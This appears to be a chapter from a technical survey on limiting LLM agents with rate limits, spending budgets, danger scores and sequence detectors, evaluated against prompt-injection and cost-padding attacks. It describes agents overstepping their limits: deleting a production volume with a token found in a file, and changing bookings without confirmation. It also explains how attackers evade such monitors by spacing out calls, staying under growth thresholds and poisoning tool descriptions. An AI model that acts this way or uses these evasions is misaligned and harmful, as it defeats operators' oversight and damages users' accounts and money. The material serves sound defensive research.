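A rate limit therefore bounds the loss only if there is also a limit on how long the agent can run unnoticed. During office hours, someone may notice within a few minutes, but overnight the same rate limit gives very little protection. A session budget of $500 stops the agent at the tenth full refund, whatever the time. However, a long, legitimate session will also reach the budget, and then somebody has to decide whether to raise it.

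Rate limits hardly help when a single call is catastrophic, as the deletion at PocketOS was. A bucket must hold at least one token for the tool to be usable, so the bound given by the formula can never fall below h.

A company can sometimes make h smaller by limiting records instead of calls. A call that deletes a list of accounts, or a database command with no condition attached, counts as one call but may remove every record. A validator with a record limit can refuse such a call if it can count the affected records first, for example by running a count query with the same condition. A storage volume has no smaller unit to count, so it needs a different protection, such as a prerequisite rule or a delay before the deletion becomes final.

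### What to count, and for whom

Every limit also needs a unit to count by, and each choice leaves a different gap.

| Count by | What it limits well | What it misses or causes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | One agent stuck in a loop | A second agent gets a fresh allowance |
| User | One customer with many chats | A customer with several accounts |
| Tool | Repeated use of one function | Another tool with the same effect |
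| Resource | Repeated restarts of one service | One call against each of many services |
| Whole company | All agents together | One runaway agent uses up everyone's allowance |

Limits can overlap, and usually should. A support desk could allow each user one account deletion a day and the whole company 50.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a validator that runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials. It counts allowed calls in fixed windows, with one counter per tool for the whole workspace. Opening a new session therefore doesn't give an agent more calls, but agents in the same workspace share each tool's limit. They can also make up to twice that limit in a short period that spans a window boundary.

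The tests provide little evidence of how well these limits work. Kodathala reconstructed 11 incidents from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which 20 researchers tried to make live agents misbehave, and ran them with six models. Two of the incidents involved exhausting resources, one through an infinite loop and the other by filling storage. The rate limit blocked the only attempt at the loop, and no model tried to fill the storage.

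Kodathala also found that a limit cannot restrict calls that bypass it. In trials with two agent programs whose built-in shell, file and web tools were still switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway, so a counter there would have stayed at zero.

What a limit counts matters as much as its unit. A cap of $200 per transfer or a cap of ten transfers, used alone, doesn't limit the total an agent can send. RATION, a system by Du and colleagues, has one type of rule that limits an amount in a single call and another that limits a count or a sum over the whole task.

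A company can also weight calls by danger level and give each session a single budget. The weights have to reflect the actual harm, because using the levels themselves would equate one irreversible deletion (level 4) with four identity checks (level 1). Suppose calls at levels 0 to 4 use 0, 1, 4, 10 and 30 points, and a session has 40. An ordinary deletion after a verification uses 31 points and passes. In the support-desk session, the verification, the role grant and the export have used 15 points by 34 s, so the validator denies the deletion of C18's account, which would bring the total to 45. If the agent had skipped the role grant and the export, the validator would have allowed the deletion.

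Weighted points also let a low total in one kind of risk offset a high total in another, so an agent that exports nothing can make more role grants. RATION avoids this by tracking each quantity separately instead of combining them into a score.

### Whether refused calls count

aiAuthZ doesn't count denied calls. Kodathala's reason is that an attacker could otherwise use up the allowance with requests that were bound to fail, and the legitimate user would then be locked out. RATION doesn't count blocked or held calls either.

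This lets an agent repeat a refused call indefinitely. The calls do no direct harm, but each attempt uses another model call, and an agent that tries small variations may eventually find one that passes. A second counter that tracks refusals solves the problem. Refusals still don't reduce the allowance for the tool, but after, say, ten of them the validator pauses the session and alerts somebody. In RATION, the text the model generates after an intervention still counts towards a separate limit on text tokens, which has a similar effect.

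A call that the validator allows may take effect even if it appears to fail. A refund that timed out, for example, may have gone through, so it should count toward rate limits and budgets until someone establishes that it didn't go through.

A refusal can also lead an agent to act unsafely. In a test by Du and colleagues, a website rejected an agent's requests because the agent had made too many. Without a defence, the agent acted unsafely in 11.1% of runs, for example by probing paths nobody had asked for. With RATION, it never did. In a related test, where the requested page didn't exist, the rate was 83.3% without a defence and zero with RATION. Telling an agent when it may next make the call at least gives it a reason to wait.

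### Allowances for agents that start other agents

If an agent with a limit of 10 account deletions starts five sub-agents, and each gets its own limit of 10, the group can delete 60 accounts without any agent exceeding its limit. If each of the five starts five more with the same limit, the total rises to 31 agents and 310 deletions.

The remedy is to deduct each sub-agent's allowance from its parent's. An agent with 10 deletions left could give 4 to one sub-agent and 3 to another, keeping 3 for itself. The total stays at 10 no matter how many more agents they start.

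*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) builds this division into a Python library. Each agent has a budget for text tokens, tool calls and dollars, and an agent that hands work to another transfers part of its budget. If a parent agent has a limit on a resource, its sub-agents must have one too. The library automatically deducts the text tokens and tool calls used, but it has no model prices, so the application has to report the dollars spent.

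An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent agent with 10 calls could give a sub-agent −5 and be left with 15. It also let runs continue after the dollar budget had reached zero. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in the next version.

Concordat's published tests cover its hiding of tools from the model until the current stage of the conversation permits them, not its budgets. On τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, with simulated customers who tried to hurry the agent past the confirmation step, an ordinary agent changed bookings without a "yes" in 13 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never did, but this was guaranteed because the gate and the scorer used the same test for a "yes". Its task success didn't differ significantly from the ordinary agent's. Sikaroudi checked the ordinary agent's violations by hand. The benchmark still gave full marks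 to more than half of the tasks with a violation in the first Haiku run.

Dividing a budget among sub-agents in advance wastes whatever a sub-agent doesn't need, unless it can return the remainder. A single counter shared by the whole group avoids this waste, but it needs a lock, and one busy sub-agent can use up the budget before the others get what they need.

### Sixty-three budget overruns

Failures of money and token budgets are better documented than failures of deletion limits, because every agent spends money when it runs. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed cases between 2023 and 2026 in which an agent overran its expected cost. Another 47 entries are mostly requests for budget features or developers' admissions that such features were missing.

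Overspending that would be modest for a company is painful for an individual. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending. Another spent $235 in four days because Claude Code kept compacting its context in a loop. In a third project, a component that observed the agent's work sent up to two million text tokens to a model in a single call.

Retry loops were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. In 12 entries the toolkit had no working way to set an overall budget, and 11 arose when agents handed work to other agents. These groups are rough, since a second reader who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately with the first. Khan looked for projects with cost problems, so the catalogue can't be used to estimate how common overruns are. He found no case in which a framework had prevented an overrun before a user paid, which is unsurprising because users seldom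 report charges they avoided.

Some of these users had set a limit, but on steps rather than cost. Three well-known toolkits, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, cap steps with settings called `recursion_limit`, `max_iter` and `max_turns`. The number of steps is a poor guide to cost, because one step can use a hundred words or a hundred pages. Khan reproduced a retry loop from the catalogue using three model providers and a spending cap of about half a cent. With the step limits, spending exceeded the cap by up to 1,395%.

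Dollar limits did better but still failed when they checked the bill after each call, because the call that exceeded the budget had already run. In a test with Claude Sonnet 4 and a budget of two cents, all five existing methods overspent in all 30 runs. Khan's own library never overspent. It estimates the highest price of a call beforehand, reserves that amount, and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.

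With a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimate as Khan's library also stayed within budget every time, so the result didn't depend on the programming language. The library is written in Rust so that a program that copies a budget, or spends it after giving it away, doesn't compile. This matters when several agents share a budget. Sub-agents that drew on a counter without a lock overspent in all 30 test runs. A correct lock prevented every overrun, so the library protects developers who would have forgotten to add one.

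Reserving the highest possible price for each call may lead the validator to refuse calls that would have fit the budget. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times a call's actual cost. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls reduced the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact count removed nearly all of the excess but added one to two seconds to every call. None of these estimates is reliable for reasoning models, because providers can bill for hidden text beyond the maximum output length that the program requested.

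### Costs that grow faster than the number of calls

A cap on calls is a particularly poor cap on cost in long sessions. Because the harness sends the whole history to the model each time, the user pays for the first tool result again on every later call. If the initial prompt has P text tokens and each result adds T, the total input over N calls is:

```
N × P  +  N × (N − 1) / 2 × T
```

With a prompt of 1,000 text tokens and results of 2,000 tokens each, ten calls use 100,000 tokens and twenty use 400,000, so doubling the number of calls quadruples token use.

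In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) study attackers who exploit this. The attacker controls a tool that the agent already uses, such as a weather service or a debugging aid. The tool returns a plausible answer padded with useless text and suggests another query. It doesn't need to steal anything or change the user's task, so a rule that forbids certain actions wouldn't catch the attack.

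In 243 runs with six model families, the worst session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call. At list prices, the most expensive attack cost $3.40, compared with $0.025 for the most expensive ordinary session. Those are small sums, but an automated service may run thousands of sessions a day.

Keeping all old results raised the average cost of a session by 21 to 36%. Deleting them would avoid that cost, but agents then succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases on tasks that depended on earlier results. When a program compressed the results instead, agents succeeded in 10 or 11 of 12, depending on the provider.

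Zhang and colleagues therefore apply four limits just before a tool result enters the model's next prompt. They limit the prompt's length, its growth, further rounds of tool calls, and total spending. The growth limit applies to the difference in length between one prompt and the next, which can reveal padding long before the total looks alarming.

An attacker who knows about such a detector has several ways to avoid it, and Zhang and colleagues built attacks around them:

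- vary the size and format of the padding, so that the growth isn't constant
- spread it over several tools, so that no single tool stands out
- begin with small results and enlarge them once the session looks established
- treat each further call as a sign that the last result was below the threshold, and stay just under it

Growth detection alone is weak against the last of these, because an attacker who stays under the threshold can continue until the session ends. The cap on total spending stops such an attack. Together, the four limits contained all 41 recurring attacks under each of three settings. However, the researchers replayed recorded attacks, so the attacker couldn't respond to the defence.

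The spending limit works better when it depends on the agent's progress. An agent using Mistral Small 4 finished 13 of 24 legitimate workflows under a fixed cap of ten cents. It finished 22 under a policy that authorised more spending as it made progress, and the policy interrupted none of them early.

Such limits are rare in practice. Zhang and colleagues scanned the code of 3,830 public Model Context Protocol (MCP) projects and found some sign of one of the four kinds of limit in 71 of them, and all four in none. MCP is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, which run on servers. Its June 2025 edition included an instruction for servers to limit the rate of tool calls, but gave no number, method or unit to count by. Zhang and colleagues note that the July 2026 edition makes each request independent of earlier ones, so the host, the program that runs the agent, must assemble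 the conversation. A limit per session therefore belongs in the host, though a tool server can still count requests by credential.

### Budgets that retries can't renew

If a budget resets after each failure, an attacker can get around it by making the agent fail repeatedly. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with BA-Agent, a system that divides a task into fixed steps and gives each step a single allowance of text tokens. Retrying the step, restarting the agent or renaming it doesn't provide a new allowance.

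The system sets the allowance from ordinary runs of similar tasks, using a high value rather than the average. It follows four stages for every model call:

1. Reserve the cost of the input plus the longest permitted output.
2. Send the request.
3. Charge the actual cost, even if the call failed, and return the rest.
4. Release the result to the agent after checking it.

If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place. The system puts every text token in one of five accounts (spent, reserved, held by a step, unallocated, or kept for recovery), and the five must always add up to the original total.

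The recovery account is a budget that all steps share and that is never refilled. When a step uses up its own allowance or gets stuck, the system can draw on this account to rebuild the agent's context from verified facts and let the agent continue. The whole task also has a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues compared BA-Agent on five domains of τ²-bench with an unprotected agent that divides its work into steps in the same way but has no budgets. The two performed about equally without attacks. The table shows the results with Qwen3.8-Flash at the highest intensity of each attack. Without an attack, the unprotected agent used about 179,000 text tokens per task.

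| Attack | Text tokens, unprotected | Text tokens, BA-Agent | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 | −14 points |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | about 211,000 | −3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | +5 points |

The budget helped most against the very large result, where there was the most waste to prevent. It saved only 5% against false errors, since a few retries cost little. Under heavy padding, the agent completed 43% of its tasks with the budget and 57% without it. A hard limit on cost can therefore let an attacker stop the agent from doing its job by making it run out of money.

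When the researchers switched off the recovery account, task success under the three attacks, averaged over all intensities, fell from 55–64% to 21–31%. With the account on, runs used less than 40% of the recovery allowance on average.

BA-Agent needs a trusted program that has the list of steps in advance, confirms from the database that each one is complete, and controls every model call. A customer-service desk can meet these conditions more easily than a research assistant can. The tests used attacks fixed in advance, so they don't show what an attacker who knew how the allowances worked could do.

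### Limits from the user's request and from past runs

The hardest part of setting a limit is choosing the number. RATION gets its numbers from two sources, one of which is the user's request. A model extracts any limits in the request, such as "at most two messages" or "no more than $200", and RATION blocks any call that would exceed them.

Most requests contain no such numbers, so RATION also uses records of earlier, attack-free runs. It groups tasks by purpose and sets three thresholds for each group: one for all tool calls, one for calls that change data or contact somebody outside, and one for text tokens. Each threshold is the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of the earlier runs didn't exceed. With fewer than 20 earlier runs, it is the highest value so far.

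If new tasks resemble the old ones, about 5% of honest runs will exceed any one threshold, and up to 15% will exceed at least one of the three. Blocking all of these runs would disrupt too much legitimate work, so RATION instead holds the call and sends the agent a message that identifies which quantity is too high and instructs it to reread the user's request. If the agent still considers the call necessary, it can propose it again. After each intervention, RATION raises the threshold by 50%.

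These thresholds slow an agent down but don't limit the total damage. A threshold of 10 rises to 15 after one intervention, 22.5 after two, and about 114 after six. An agent convinced it should delete a hundred accounts has to reconsider six times. The approach relies on the agent changing its mind, which is plausible for a model that carelessly followed a planted instruction, but not for one whose own user wants the harm. Only the strict limits give a bound like h × (b + rT).

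Du and colleagues added the controls one at a time, which shows how much each contributed. DTap is the attack collection that LEANGUARD's developers also used. AgentDyn is a set of open-ended tasks in which the agent must plan from what it finds. The figures are percentages of attacks that succeeded.

| Controls in use | DTap, telecom | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 53.7 |
| Limits on single calls, from the request | 17.2 | 22.4 |
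| Also totals, from the request | 14.7 | 9.1 |
| Also a list of tools that similar tasks used | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Also thresholds from past runs | 6.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the protection came from rules that check one call at a time, such as restricting an email to the recipient the user named. The cumulative limits accounted for about 18 of the 52 points on AgentDyn, but only 2.5 of 36 on the telecom tasks. The thresholds from past runs made no difference to telecom attacks. On AgentDyn, these thresholds may have reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, which fell from 70.0% to 63.3%, although the margin of error is about 12 points. Using the 80th percentile or the highest past value instead of the 95th percentile barely changed the results.

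With all its components enabled, RATION reduced the attack success rate across all of DTap from 38.7% to 16.5% for agents using GPT-5.4. These agents completed 80.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 80.7% without RATION. On AgentDyn, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from between 47% and 63% to at most 1.4%. The researchers used the older GPT-4.1 for these three benchmarks, partly because they needed a model that was still vulnerable to the attacks.

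They also tested attacks aimed at RATION itself. One hand-written injection told the agent to answer any checkpoint by proposing the same call again, which the soft thresholds permit. It succeeded in only 0.6% of telecom cases, but it was a weak attack that worked just 9% of the time on an unprotected agent. Automated attacks, refined over up to 200 attempts per task, succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of cases.

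All of those successes came from altered tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are trustworthy. In one, a user asked how much they owed on an internet bill. The attacker had added a false rule to the billing tool's description, telling the agent to round up to the next ten dollars. The agent made a single permitted call for the right customer, which returned a balance of $75.89, and told the user they owed $80.00. When the researchers restored the original descriptions before each run and repeated the automated attacks, the attack success rate fell to 1.2%.

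## Clusters of dangerous calls and rising permissions

A rate limit on deletions counts only deletions. At the support desk, the three deletions came right after a role grant and an export of records, and that combination is more alarming than any of the calls alone. Danger levels give the validator the common scale it needs to add up different kinds of calls.

### Assigning danger levels

The support desk's levels run from 0 to 4, with an identity check at 1 and a role grant at 3. A company can choose levels by asking what a call changes, whether anyone can undo it, and what it lets the agent do next. The role grant ranks high because of what it lets the agent do next, even though an administrator could reverse it in seconds.

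Some software platforms already rank their operations. GitHub's repository roles run from Read to Admin, and Amazon's cloud service sorts every action into one of five access levels. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), who cite both examples in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering (changing settings or permissions).

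The level should also depend on the target, since reading a password file is riskier than reading a delivery date. *ClawSentry* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents that rates the tool, the target and the command separately, then uses the highest rating. Adding the ratings would count the same effect several times. For example, a shell command that deletes a folder of login keys would score for using the shell, touching the keys and deleting them.

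A single number also hides information that some rules need. Reading private data and posting a public message may both have a low level, but a rule against leaks must know which is which. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, therefore give each tool five labels:

- what it acts on (local, external or physical)
- what it does (read, write or execute)
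- how sensitive the operation is
- whether its output is trustworthy
- whether its output is personal

### Why calls that change state get the most weight

All these schemes rank writing above reading. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether calls that change state also account for most failures. They compared runs by Qwen3-Thinking-235B, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 on τ-bench's airline and shop tasks with a successful reference run for each task. For every run, they counted how many more or fewer state-changing calls the agent made than the reference, and did the same for its other calls. They used logistic regression to estimate how each difference affected the odds of success.

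In *SABER*, state-changing calls made up only 14 to 18% of steps. Each extra or missing state-changing call reduced the odds of success by 55 to 92% on airline tasks and by 87 to 96% on shop tasks, depending on the model. A 92% reduction would take an agent from an 80% chance of success (odds of 4 to 1) to a 24% chance (odds of 0.32 to 1). An extra or missing read had far less effect. The exact figures are uncertain because *SABER* also reports a 96% reduction for Claude on airline tasks, which is outside the 55 to 92% range it gives for those tasks.

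τ-bench's scoring explains part of this result. The benchmark compares the final database with the correct one, so an agent that issues an unwanted refund usually fails the task, while an unnecessary lookup leaves the database unchanged. The regression also treats a missing refund like an unwanted one, although only the unwanted refund is a dangerous call. The study supports checking state-changing calls most closely, but it doesn't show whether a deletion should weigh four times as much as an identity check.

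Cuadron and colleagues built a safeguard on this finding. It asks the user to confirm each state-changing call (about one turn in six), reminds the model of the rules just before the call, and removes irrelevant history from the context. Qwen3-Thinking's success rate rose by a relative 28% on airline tasks and 11% on shop tasks. Simulated users gave the confirmations. The figures combine the effects of all three measures, so they don't show how much the confirmations helped. The safeguard also has a gap, because the agent's next action after the user replies runs without another check, even if the agent has changed the call.

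### Two kinds of escalation

An agent can become more dangerous during a session without gaining new permissions. If the support agent could delete accounts from the start, then only its behaviour escalates when it moves from reading orders to deleting strangers' accounts. The role grant at 30 s, by contrast, expands what the agent can do. The grant harms nobody by itself, but every later call in the session can use the new role.

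A detector that looks for clusters of dangerous calls can miss growth in permissions if the agent acquires them slowly, because one new role a week never forms a cluster. An agent can also gain permissions without being granted them. At PocketOS, the coding agent became able to delete a production volume when it read an access token in an unrelated file, which counts as a read, level 0, on the support desk's scale. Parkinson and colleagues therefore define an agent's effective authority as everything it can cause to happen, including through credentials and tool servers it can reach.

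Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation more broadly, as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's request. Deleting C18 would count even if the agent had always had permission to delete accounts. This definition matches the concern, but a validator can't apply it directly because nobody has a list of the minimum actions when the request arrives. In practice, detectors look for signs such as a run of dangerous calls or a new permission.

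### Three detectors on the support-desk session

The simplest detector counts dangerous calls in a time window. The support desk's cluster rule denies the third call of level 3 or higher within 60 seconds.

Another method keeps a running score that halves every 30 seconds and adds the danger level of each proposed call. With a limit of 8:

```
on a proposed call of level d at time t:
    score = score × 2^(−(t − last) / 30) + d
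    last = t
    deny if score > 8
```

The validator stores only the score and the time of the last update. By 34 s, after the role grant and the export, the score is 5.2. Four seconds later it has decayed to 4.8, and the proposed deletion of C18 raises it to 8.8.

The third detector checks for a jump of two or more levels from the last allowed call. The table shows each detector's verdict when run alone.

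| Call | Level | Third dangerous call in 60 s | Decaying score, limit 8 | Jump of two or more levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant role, 30 s | 3 | allow | 3.6, allow | deny |
| Export records, 34 s | 2 | allow | 5.2, allow | deny |
| Delete C18, 38 s | 4 | allow | 8.8, deny | deny |
| Delete C19, 41 s | 4 | deny | 12.2, deny | deny |
| Delete C20, 44 s | 4 | deny | 15.4, deny | deny |

The score stops the first deletion because it includes the export, which is too mild for the window rule to count. With a limit of 10 instead of 8, the score would have let C18's deletion through. Nine identity checks in eight seconds would also exceed the limit, even though they aren't dangerous, because adding levels treats two identity checks as equal to one export.

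The window drops old calls and the score decays, so an agent can avoid triggering either by spacing out its calls. If it deletes one account every 30 seconds, the score halves between deletions and each deletion adds 4. The total climbs from 4 to 6 to 7 and approaches 8 without exceeding it, so the agent can delete 120 accounts in an hour. The window rule also allows 120 an hour, since it permits two dangerous calls a minute. A hard cap on deletions per session would prevent this.

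The pseudocode also counts refused calls, so after three refusals the agent has to wait until about 102 s for another deletion to pass. If the score included only allowed calls, it would fall to 4 by 46 s, and the agent could then delete C18.

The jump rule should ignore refused calls. If the validator compared each call with the last proposed call, the refused deletion of C18 would set the level to 4, and the deletion of C19 would no longer be a jump. Even the version above lets an agent climb one level at a time by verifying a customer, exporting records, granting itself a role and then deleting an account. It also denies an ordinary deletion of C17 after an identity check, because the level jumps from 1 to 4. The rule is better for flagging calls for review than for blocking them.

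### A legitimate bulk clean-up

Suppose a manager asks the agent to delete 20 test accounts. The agent reads the list and then proposes a deletion every three seconds, so the job should take about a minute.

The window rule denies the third deletion and then allows two a minute, which lengthens the job to about nine minutes. The score reaches 11.2 at the third deletion. If the agent waits for the score to fall, it can delete one account every 30 seconds, and the job again takes about nine minutes. It takes longer if the agent keeps retrying, because each refused attempt raises the score. The jump rule blocks every deletion, but if somebody approves the first, the other 19 pass without an alarm.

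The detectors delay the deletions whether or not they are proper, because they don't have access to the manager's instruction. Raising the limit for the whole session would help the manager, but it would also help an attacker who took over the agent halfway through. A narrower exception would record the manager's instruction as an approval to delete 20 named accounts and leave those deletions out of the count. Deleting any account not on the list would still add 4 to the score.

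### ClawSentry's session score and its memory of refusals

Companies can set the limits by hand or derive them from past sessions. ClawSentry comes with defaults. Its session-risk rating, called D4, is the higher of two signals. One is the number of recent high-risk events, and the other is the frequency of calls:

| Calls | Period | Effect on D4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to one tool | 5 s | set to 2 |
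| 20 to one tool | 60 s | at least 1 |
| 60 in total | 60 s | at least 1 |

The support-desk session made eight calls in 44 seconds, which would not trigger any of these frequency thresholds. The count of high-risk events could flag the session because the count doesn't depend on speed.

D4 is one part of an overall score for each call:

```
base  = 0.40 × highest of (tool, target, command)
      + 0.25 × D4
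      + 0.15 × (distrust of the agent)
score = base × (1 + 0.70 × (signs of injection) / 3)
```

These weights come from the high-security setting in Wang and colleagues' tests, where a score of 0.5 marks medium risk, 1.2 high risk and 1.8 critical risk. A burst of ten calls to one tool adds 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which by itself only reaches the medium threshold. A plain read of an ordinary file normally counts as low risk before ClawSentry calculates the score, so a fast series of such reads may raise no alarm. ClawSentry uses the score mostly to decide how closely to examine a call. Fixed rules settle the clear cases, a language model reviews uncertain ones, and a second reviewer with read-only tools investigates what remains.

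When ClawSentry blocks a call, it also records the capability and the target instead of the exact command. If the agent then tries to achieve the same effect with a different tool, ClawSentry compares the new call with that record. At the support desk, a blocked `delete_account(C18)` would match a later database command that deletes the same account. ClawSentry identifies exact repeats and clear destructive equivalents without a model, and sends less certain matches to the reviewer.

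This memory is the only session-level part the researchers removed on its own. They ran this test with GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex on 60 cases from SkillsSafety, a benchmark of malicious skill packages.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|
| Complete ClawSentry | 12.73% | 25.45% |
| Without the memory of refusals | 19.30% | 29.82% |
| Without the review of new packages | 23.73% | 30.51% |

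The increase from 12.73% to 19.30% is in the expected direction, but it amounts to about four more successful attacks, which could be chance. No test isolates the frequency thresholds or D4, so these results don't show whether the "10 calls in 5 seconds" threshold stopped any attacks.

With the complete system, the attack success rate across five agents was 9.09 to 15.03%, compared with 33.5 to 49.7% in the benchmark's published results for the same agents without protection. Task success with malicious packages present fell by 5.0 to 14.7 percentage points, but the agents still completed 98.7% of clean tasks with clean packages. Much of the protection came from reviewing packages before the agent made any call with them. The attacks came from existing benchmarks and were written without knowledge of ClawSentry's rules.

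### Suspicious sequences in AIRGuard

A high score shows that a session is dangerous, but not what the agent is trying to do. Particular sequences can be more informative. *AIRGuard* keeps a ledger of each action, the authority behind it, its estimated risk, the validator's decision and the observed effect. It calculates a cumulative risk from the ledger and steps up its response when it finds patterns such as these:

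- the agent reads a secret, then sends data over the network
- it generates a script, then runs it
- it changes a configuration, then installs something that will keep running after the task
- it adds a hidden recipient, then sends the email

A plain danger score could rate the third pattern no higher than a series of legitimate configuration changes. But the patterns also occur in ordinary work. A programmer's agent routinely generates scripts and runs them, so AIRGuard also checks who authorised the action and how trusted the source and target are.

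The table shows results without and with AIRGuard, in percent. AgentTrap contains 91 attacks, mostly hidden in skills and helper files, and 50 ordinary tasks. DTAP-150 contains 100 attacks and 50 ordinary tasks in areas such as finance and telecom.

| Model | AgentTrap, attacks succeeded | AgentTrap, ordinary tasks done | DTAP-150, attacks succeeded | DTAP-150, ordinary tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
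| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 → 3.3 | 88 → 84 | 18 → 6 | 94 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.3 → 5.5 | 88 → 84 | 7 → 1 | 90 → 72 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.2 → 8.8 | 94 → 90 | 22 → 4 | 86 → 75 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 63.7 → 9.9 | 94 → 94 | 27 → 3 | 90 → 78 |

AIRGuard reduced successful attacks for every model, but on DTAP-150 it also lowered the agents' completion of ordinary tasks by 11 to 18 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had resisted most of those attacks unaided. With AIRGuard, successful attacks on it fell by 6 points, and its task completion fell by 18.

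It isn't clear that the sequence patterns contributed much, because the ablation compares the full guard only with a version that puts the policy in the model's prompt. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, the prompt version reduced attack success from 22% to 17%, and the full guard reduced it to 4%. In several case studies, the guard stopped the attack because the attack required running a script, which the task didn't authorize. A list of permitted actions could have stopped these attacks without session history.

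The attacks that still succeeded also suggest that some actions are mislabelled before the sequence check, and a sequence rule can't fire if one of its steps has the wrong label. With the two GPT models, 17 attacks on AgentTrap got past AIRGuard, and in 11 of them AIRGuard failed to recognise the decisive action as risky.

### ChainWatch, a design traced on paper

In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose a detector that infers which of six stages an attack has reached: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement (spreading to other servers or agents) or exfiltration (sending data out). They call the framework a design specification and haven't tested it on recorded sessions.

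Tool calls are not labeled with their stage, so the design uses a hidden Markov model, which treats the stages as a sequence of hidden states that produces the visible sequence of calls. The model needs the probability of moving from each stage to every other and the probability of each kind of call in each stage. ChainWatch describes each call with 20 numbers covering the type of tool, the sensitivity of the arguments, the flow of data, the timing, and signs of manipulation in the output.

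A simplified example with invented numbers shows one step of the calculation. Suppose that before the role grant at 30 s, the model's estimated probability is 10% that the session is now in the escalation stage and 90% that it is still in trust building, and that role grants make up 20% of calls during escalation and 1% during trust building. Multiplying each stage's probability by its share of role grants gives 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.020 for escalation and 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009 for trust building. After the role grant, the probability of escalation is therefore 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.009), or about 69%.

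Narayan and colleagues give no such probabilities. They specify only that forward moves should be more likely than backward ones and that jumps of more than two stages should be unlikely, and they leave the values to future training on labelled sessions. Five rules would then examine the stages and features of the last ten calls:

| Rule | What it looks for | Response |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Reconnaissance, then immediate access to sensitive data | warn |
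| R2 | Sensitive data moving while the agent uses two or more servers | warn |
| R3 | A late-stage read, then a network call with that data within five calls | block |
| R4 | A jump of two or more stages | warn |
| R5 | A configuration change at the escalation stage or later | block |

The paper applies these rules to five attacks from the literature. In one, an agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds the attacker as a payee and transfers money. Narayan and colleagues assign stages 1, 2, 4 and 6 to the four calls, so R4 fires when the agent adds the payee, and R3 fires at the transfer. But they chose the stages and feature values themselves, so the exercise shows only that the rules fit the chosen scenario. It doesn't test whether a trained model would label the calls this way. In another example, a jump triggers a critical alert, although the rules define R4 as only a warning.

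A customer paying a new plumber would make the same four calls in the same order. All six of ChainWatch's states are stages of an attack, so the model has no state for an honest session. It could label harmless calls as trust building, but it would still have to assign a legitimate payment to a later stage. Because attacks are rare, even occasional errors like this could make most of its alarms false.

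An attacker can also work around the design's fixed distances. If the agent makes six harmless calls between reading a secret and sending it, the read and the send are too far apart for R3's limit of five calls. The paper assumes the attacker can't find out these settings. At the support desk, R5 might block the role grant at 30 s, provided the trained model placed that call at the escalation stage or later.

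### SEAgent's graph of what influenced a call

A role grant is more suspicious if text from a stranger led to it. SEAgent, the system by Ji and colleagues, records possible influences in a graph. The user, the agents, the tool calls and the databases are points in the graph, and an arrow shows that information passed from one to another. In one example, a text message contains an instruction to have another agent uninstall Slack:

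```
user → SMS agent → settings agent → uninstall_app(Slack)
            ↑
    message from outside
```

Before a call runs, SEAgent looks for a forbidden path that ends at it. A policy names the kinds of points on the path and the labels they must have. In simplified form, its main rule against prompt injection is:

```
deny   tool A → anything → tool B
if     A returns unfiltered data from outside
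       and B writes or executes
       and B has moderate or high sensitivity
```

At the support desk, the customer can write in the order note, so the company might label `read_orders` as returning unfiltered outside data. A path would then lead from the note through the agent to the role grant, so SEAgent would deny the grant at 30 s. It would deny the three deletions for the same reason. It would also deny a proper deletion of C17 in the same round, because the agent had already read the note.

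With a single agent, such a path exists whenever the outside data arrived earlier in the round, so the rule works much like a ban on an ordered pair of calls. The graph is more useful with several agents. If an untrusted search agent asks a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door, the lock agent's call looks normal by itself, but the path shows that the request came from the search agent.

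SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' context after each round, which runs from a user's request until the agents stop making calls. Otherwise, one web search would make every later request look suspicious. Clearing only the graph would be unsafe, because an injected instruction could remain in the context and affect the next round. When a new request needs earlier information, a memory model selects the relevant entries, and SEAgent restores their connections in the graph.

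With this design, no attack succeeded on InjecAgent or AgentDojo. Against the unprotected agent, 39.14% of AgentDojo attacks had succeeded. On API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms in tasks with one or two tools, but it wrongly stopped two of the tasks with three or more (5.13%). In both, an agent looked something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment.

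The low rate of false alarms may not carry over to other tasks. On AgentDojo, a similar rule in FORGE blocked most of the agent's legitimate work, and Ji and colleagues didn't measure SEAgent's false alarms there.

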